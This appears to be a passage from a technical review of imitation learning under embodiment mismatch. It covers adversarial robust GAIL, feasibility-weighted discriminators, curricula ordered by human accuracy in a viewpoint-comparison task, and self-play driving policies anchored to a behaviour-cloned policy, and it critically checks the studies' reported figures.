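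That second feature matters when every demonstrator differs from the learner in the same way. In the Same-Different task, all the volunteers walked freely rather than on a grid. The weights would rank them by how closely their paths happened to fit the viewpoints, but no subset of the recordings comes from a demonstrator with the learner's abilities.

### When the simulator's physics are wrong

Sometimes the learner trains in an inaccurate simulator but will be deployed in the expert's environment. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) prepares the learner for this by adding an opponent to state-only GAIL. At each step, the learner's action takes effect with probability α, and otherwise the opponent's does. The opponent learns to choose the most damaging action available. With α = 0.95, it controls about 5 steps in every 100, so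 the learner has to find a policy that can withstand occasional harmful actions.

Viano and colleagues trained experts on five simulated control tasks. They trained the learners in versions where the robot's mass or joint friction was between half and twice the original, then tested them in the expert's version. With a well-chosen α, the learners generally did better than those trained with ordinary state-only GAIL. The same was true in a continuous grid world where a force sometimes pulled the learner towards a bad region. These results are averages over only three runs. Choosing α also required some testing in the expert's version, and too strong an opponent makes the learner overcautious.

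The mathematics shows which errors this can cover. If T(s′ | s, a) is the simulator's rule for the next state, the opponent effectively replaces it with

α T(s′ | s, a) + (1 − α) Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, b),

where π is the opponent's policy. Every term is something the simulator can already do. This is adequate for a joint that is stiffer than expected, but no mixture of moves between six viewpoints produces a person leaning sideways. The method also answers a different question, since Solbach and Tsotsos judged their learners in the simulator and never returned them to the real room.

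### Learning feasibility from experience

The most recent of these methods judges feasibility while the learner is still training. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, start from the fact that anything a robot has already done is something it can do. They train a second network to compress and reconstruct the robot's own changes of state. The network does this well for familiar movements and badly for unfamiliar ones, so a large error e on a demonstrated movement suggests that the robot cannot perform it. The weight is

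f = (τ_high − e) / (τ_high − τ_low), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

If the thresholds τ_low and τ_high are 0.1 and 0.5, an error of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.75 and an error of 0.6 gives 0.

This weight multiplies the expert's part of the discriminator's loss. Repeating the earlier derivation with the extra factor gives an ideal output of

D = f p_E / (f p_E + p_π).

When a change of state is equally common in the expert's and the learner's data, a weight of 1 gives D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.693, while a weight of 0.1 gives D = 0.09 and a reward of 0.095. The robot therefore gains little from trying movements it seems unable to make. Each change of state has its own weight, so the learner can use the good parts of a demonstration and ignore the rest.

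Takebayashi and colleagues first tested this on a point that has to travel 8 metres without exceeding a speed limit. In one version, half the demonstrations followed the right path too fast. In the other, only two of the five demonstrated paths were possible within the learner's limits. They then recorded 30 human demonstrations of reaching for an object and picking it up, using a device that needs no robot. The learner, a four-legged robot with a gripper, trained in a simulator and then repeated the task in reality.

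| Test | With feasibility weights | State-only GAIL | Weights for demonstration quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point, two speeds | 90% | 15% | 20% |
| Moving point, five paths | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Simulated robot, random targets | 85.8% | 35.4% | 26.4% |
| Real robot, all 40 trials | 75% | 15% | 15% |

The weights changed as intended. In the test with two speeds, the average weight rose from 0.14 early in training to 0.92 at the end for the slow demonstrations, and from 0.02 to 0.14 for the fast ones. On the four-legged robot, the method learned to give less weight to steep body tilts. The policy trained with quality weights instead copied these tilts and drove its gripper into the ground.

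These are the best results for any method in this family on human recordings from outside the simulator, with some qualifications. Takebayashi and colleagues deliberately included movements that would be hard for the robot, such as fast reaches and steep tilts, so the other methods faced an unusually difficult dataset. The real-robot tests had only ten trials per target setting. The robot also started with a trained walking policy, so the learner only had to choose speeds, turns, body tilt and when to close the gripper.

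The basic assumption is also risky, because a movement the robot has never tried looks the same as one it cannot make. Takebayashi and colleagues reduce this risk by loosening the thresholds as training proceeds. They also note that the weights depend only on the robot's own movement, so they don't account for obstacles or uneven ground that could make a familiar movement impossible.

This method would probably change very little on the Same-Different grids. If the learner can jump to any viewpoint, it can make every change of state in the converted recordings, and on the smallest grid it would soon have made them all. The weights would then approach 1, and the method would reduce to ordinary state-only GAIL. Feasibility weights detect movements the learner cannot make, but the conversion to a grid has already replaced those with movements it can make, which may no longer serve the same purpose.

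### What conversion has already removed

A demonstrator who stands still and one who leans sideways for a better view have identical records if the conversion assigns both to the same viewpoint. A feasibility method then gives both records the same weight, an encoder the same token, and a discriminator the same output D.

No later processing can separate them again. Let X be the original recording, Y the converted one and A the right answer. For anything a program computes from Y alone, written g(Y),

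I(A; g(Y)) ≤ I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; X),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is a standard result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. Fitting new viewpoints to the recordings can help only if the researcher goes back to X. Recording new volunteers at the learner's controls avoids the loss for them, but it does nothing for the 791 trials that already exist.

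State-only imitation also leaves out the recorded answers, so the learner has to get that information from BC, a discriminator that also receives actions, or a reward for correct answers.

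## Using human data alongside a task reward

A reward for correct answers defines success, so the human recordings only have to make success easier to find or influence how the learner achieves it. Some of the work above combines the two. Grislain and colleagues added crash penalties to BC, Sohm and colleagues started PPO from a clone, and Unity recommends pairing a task reward with a weak GAIL reward. Human data can also play a smaller part, by setting the order of the learner's problems or by slightly biasing the learner towards human habits.

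### Human accuracy as a guide to lesson order

Curriculum learning starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, notes that most human teaching works this way, but AI researchers have used it little because well-sorted problems are hard to find. The problems in the Same-Different task are already partly sorted by the complexity of the shapes and the angle between them.

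Solbach and Tsotsos wrote two lesson plans of thirteen lessons each. The first, based on intuition, starts with easy shapes. Lessons 1 to 3 show them at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, one angle per lesson, and lesson 4 mixes the three angles. Lessons 5 to 8 repeat this with medium shapes and lessons 9 to 12 with hard ones, and lesson 13 mixes everything.

The second plan uses the accuracy of the human volunteers. With easy shapes, people did best at 0 degrees and worst at 180, so the first four lessons stay the same. With medium and hard shapes, they did best at 90 degrees, so that angle comes first. The two plans therefore differ only in the order of lessons 5 to 7 and 9 to 11. The study's text gives the order for these lessons as 90, 0, 180, which matches the human ranking, but its list of lessons has 90, 180, 0.

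Solbach and Tsotsos trained PPO on the task reward with each plan, without demonstrations. The table gives the accuracy on each grid. The captions of the study's two graphs appear to be swapped, so the table follows the study's text.

| Viewpoints | PPO, random order | Intuitive lessons | Human-informed lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.1% | 95.88% | 96.8% |
| 12 | about 50% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 24 | about 50% | 92.62% | 93.81% |
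| 48 | about 50% | 0% | 78.6% |
| 72 | about 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 96 | about 50% | 0% | 50% |

Most of the improvement came from having lessons at all. With the intuitive plan, which used no human data, PPO went from guessing to 97.9% on the grid with 12 viewpoints. The human-informed plan added 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points on the three smallest grids, and its only large advantage was on the grid with 48 viewpoints. Neither plan helped on the two largest grids, and the human-informed plan also failed in the continuous room.

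A rough calculation suggests that lessons help by making a useful rule much easier to distinguish from lucky guessing. In a random mix, about one trial in nine has easy shapes at 0 degrees. A learner that finds a rule for those trials and guesses on the rest earns an average reward of about 0.11. In lesson 1, the same rule earns it an average of 1.

### How much the human order contributed

The result on 48 viewpoints is the main evidence that human data helped, and it is weak. The averages leave out failed runs, so the 78.6% may come from all twelve runs or only one. Solbach and Tsotsos also did not test other lesson orders, which would have shown how much the results vary when the order is not based on human data.

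The intuitive plan's 0% is also odd. Guessing would get half the answers right, so these learners had presumably stopped answering. On the 6-viewpoint grid, one run with the intuitive plan suddenly fell to zero reward after 18 million episodes, and Solbach and Tsotsos attribute this to the learner forgetting what it had learned. If something similar happened with 48 viewpoints, unstable training may have caused the 0%, rather than a worse order of lessons.

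The human ranking is fragile too. In the original experiment, Solbach and Tsotsos found that people were 94.82% accurate on medium shapes at 90 degrees and 94.18% accurate across all angles. With about 94 trials per combination of shape level and angle, the lead over the other two angles is roughly one extra correct answer. For hard shapes, they report 90% for the best angle and 91.2% for all angles together. An average can't be higher than the accuracy at the best angle, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

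If Solbach and Tsotsos had sorted the lessons by people's response time rather than accuracy, the human-informed order would have matched the intuitive one. People generally answered fastest at 0 degrees and slowest at 180, and the effect of angle was statistically much clearer on response time (p < 0.0001) than on accuracy (p = 0.041).

### Why lesson order survives the semantic gap

Sorting lessons requires only the accuracy for each combination of shape level and angle, so there is no need to round positions, infer actions or decide how many steps a long look should take. The shapes and angles are the same in the real and virtual rooms, so "hard shapes at 90 degrees" means the same thing in both.

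The drawback is that very little human data reaches the learner. The medium lessons can be arranged in six orders and the hard ones in six, giving 36 plans, and the human results only determine which one is used. A researcher with enough computing time could try all 36 without recording anyone.

The method also assumes that what is hard for people is hard for the learner. Solbach and Tsotsos report that their learner struggled most with lessons 9 and 10, where human accuracy also declines. But lesson 9 introduces the hard shapes, so we would expect almost any learner to struggle there. In both plans, one of these two lessons covers hard shapes at 90 degrees, which people reportedly found the easiest of the hard combinations.

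Evidence from chess gives a further reason for caution. In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) sorted puzzles by how strong a chess model had to be to solve them. Training a weak model on these puzzles from easiest to hardest worked better than using an order based on human difficulty ratings. Part of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles, because even the reverse order beat the human ratings. Still, easy-to-hard did best among the orders that used the same puzzles.

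Lessons don't always help. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on logic problems, found that neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy training matched a uniform mix overall. But on the Same-Different grids, the random mix failed. Lessons may matter most when a learner gets almost no useful reward from the full range of problems.

### Human driving as an anchor

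Cornelisse and colleagues use human data to influence how the learner behaves. Their simulated drivers get +1 for coming within 2 metres of their destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. During training, copies of the same policy control all the road users (self-play), so the other drivers improve along with the learner.

Self-play with such a simple reward can produce drivers that are skilled but strange. Nothing in the reward forbids driving on the wrong side of the road, and copies of one policy can get used to each other's odd habits. An earlier self-play system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine separately tuned reward terms to produce natural driving. Cornelisse and colleagues kept the simple reward and added human data in two steps:

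1. Train a policy τ with BC on converted human drives, then freeze it. This policy is the anchor.
2. Train a new policy π from scratch with PPO, adding a penalty for differing from the anchor.

The penalty is

λ · E[ Σₐ τ(a | o) ln( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ) ],

where E is the average over the observations o that the learner meets while it drives. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the anchor to the learner, which is zero when both give every action the same probability. The weight λ is 0.075.

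Suppose the anchor brakes at a junction with probability 0.8 and continues with probability 0.2. If the learner brakes half the time, the divergence is 0.19 and the penalty is 0.014. If it brakes 1% of the time, the divergence rises to 3.19 and the penalty to 0.24. The learner can still deviate from the anchor, but only where doing so earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

Apart from a constant, this penalty is the BC loss with the anchor's probabilities as labels. Ordinary BC computes its loss on the states people visited, while this penalty is computed on the states the learner visits. DAgger also trains on labels for the learner's states, but it gets them from the expert. The anchor can label any number of states without further human work, although its labels may be poor in states unlike those in its training data.

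The direction of the divergence affects what happens when the anchor is wrong. The more common penalty swaps π and τ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for that version, which is proportional to

τ(a) · exp(R(a) / λ),

where R(a) is the reward for action a. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, so does this policy, however large the reward.

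With Cornelisse and colleagues' direction, the learner can escape. Take a single choice in which the anchor always picks an action worth 0 and never picks one worth 1. If the learner picks the anchor's action with probability p, its reward minus the penalty is

(1 − p) + λ ln p.

This is highest at p = λ = 0.075, so the learner takes the better action 92.5% of the time. A trained anchor rarely gives an action exactly zero probability, but one trained on very little data can come close.

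### How little driving data was enough

Cornelisse and colleagues trained anchors on sets of 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 nine-second drives (about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours, respectively). The self-play stage lasted 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The policies were tested on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A drive counts as a success if the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road. For comparison, the last column gives results for SMART, an imitation model trained to predict traffic from recordings.

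| Human driving data | Success, anchor alone | Success, self-play | All collisions, self-play | At-fault collisions, self-play | At-fault collisions, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | – |
| 10 minutes | 24.2% | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 37.1% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 53.8% | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 66.6% | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
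| 52 days | – | – | – | – | 1.6% |

Self-play succeeded in 96.7% of drives without human data and in 96.8% when anchored to a BC policy trained on 30 minutes of human data. The BC policy alone succeeded in 37.1%. Adding human data to self-play made almost no difference to how often the car arrived safely, but it cut the collisions the car caused by two-thirds.

Anchored self-play with 30 minutes of human data also caused less than half as many collisions as SMART with 52 days of data. But SMART had no task reward and learned from at most about 225 million recorded steps, while the self-play policies practised for 20 billion steps. The comparison shows that a reward and a fast simulator can replace a lot of human data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor.

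The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of the information taken from human driving. The simulator took its roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which contain 125 hours of traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues used only 10 scenes, the policy with the 30-minute anchor caused a collision in 14% of drives, the same rate as without an anchor. Scene information is much easier to use than human actions, but the method needs a lot of it.

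Anchoring also made cars leave the road more often, in 1.1% to 1.4% of drives compared with 0.6% without an anchor. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for a smaller forerunner of the method. Averaged over ten training runs, anchoring reduced the share of drivers reaching their goal from 93.6% to 91.1% and raised the collision rate from 3.3% to 5.0%. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise treats reaching the goal and driving like a human as competing aims and varies the weight on each. Its anchor is a version of SMART that, according to Cornelisse and colleagues, was trained on the full set of 500,000 scenes.

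### Why ten minutes was too little on some measures

The 10-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions compared with using no human data, but it also lowered the success rate and increased total collisions. The likely reason is that the anchor was poor. It predicted the exact human action in only 23.4% of new cases, and its average loss was 15.7, compared with 1.3 for the 30-hour anchor. A loss of 15.7 corresponds to giving the human's action a probability of about one in six million, which means the anchor was badly overconfident.

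*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that an overconfident anchor can slow or prevent learning even when its average action is good, because the penalty and its gradients become enormous. This probably did not happen here, because with the divergence in Cornelisse and colleagues' direction, a completely certain anchor produces an ordinary BC loss. More likely, the learner was imitating bad actions. The weight λ was the same for all four anchors, so the penalty was weighted as heavily for the worst anchor as for the best. A smaller weight might have helped, but Cornelisse and colleagues do not report testing one.

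On 200 harder scenes, chosen because many paths crossed, the 10-minute anchor raised the success rate from 90.8% to 92.3% and cut at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 3.0%. Human conventions presumably matter more when drivers have to give way to each other, so even a poor imitation of them can help.

### What each method needs

The anchor and the learner must have the same list of actions, because the penalty compares their probabilities one action at a time. The driving data met this condition well. In the replay test, the converted actions kept the car within about 10 centimetres of the human path on average.

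| | Lesson order | BC anchor |
|---|---|---|
| What people provide | Accuracy in each condition | An observation and an action for every step |
| Conversion of actions | None | Nearly exact in the driving study |
| What the task must have | Conditions of graded difficulty | A reward the learner can earn |
| What the human data influence | Whether the learner finds a solution | Which solution it prefers |

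An anchor made from the Same-Different recordings would have every fault introduced by converting them, including the shortage of answers. It is also doubtful that the anchor would help on the larger grids, because PPO in random order finds no solution there for it to refine.

Solbach and Tsotsos's BC runs almost certainly combined imitation with the task reward, which makes them a cruder form of this method. But their imitation updates probably far outweighed PPO's, and they used the recorded states instead of states the learner reached itself. The driving policy also had a memory and about 200 times as many practice steps as the limit in the Same-Different study. Given these differences, the success in driving does not show that the Same-Different learner would have succeeded with weaker imitation.

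### The cost of relying on a task reward

Both methods require someone to write a reward that a program can calculate. This is easy in the Same-Different task, because the simulator's state shows whether the two objects match, and fairly easy for collisions. Writing a reward is much harder when a robot has to tidy a room to its owner's liking, and people often turn to demonstrations in such cases because they can't write down what they want.

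A learner may also satisfy the reward in a way no person would. With the intuitive lessons, the Same-Different learner took an average of 22.21 looks on the grid with 6 viewpoints. That grid has only 12 different views, so on average at least ten of those looks showed it nothing new. With the human-informed lessons on 12 viewpoints, it needed 5.11 looks, far fewer than a person, and favoured the place that showed both objects. Human accuracy had shaped the order of its lessons, but nothing encouraged it to look at objects as people do.

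The driving reward had a similar side effect of making drivers trained without an anchor hurry, because the discount makes a reward worth more if it comes sooner. These drivers finished in 38 steps on average, while those trained with an anchor took 64 and stayed much closer to the human pace. Crashes were also less severe with an anchor, with the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%.

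Anchoring self-play to 30 minutes of human data raised its score on a standard measure of realism from 0.680 to 0.725, but more data did not improve it further. SMART scored higher, at 0.755, but caused more collisions, so driving like a person and driving safely are partly separate goals.

Whether unusual behaviour matters depends on the learner's purpose. A program that only has to compare objects can look at them in any way, but a model of human vision has to look at them as people do. Unusual behaviour also matters for a car, because it shares the road with people who expect it to behave like other cars. Cornelisse and colleagues tested this only with recorded drivers and simple rule-based ones, so how real drivers would respond is still unknown.
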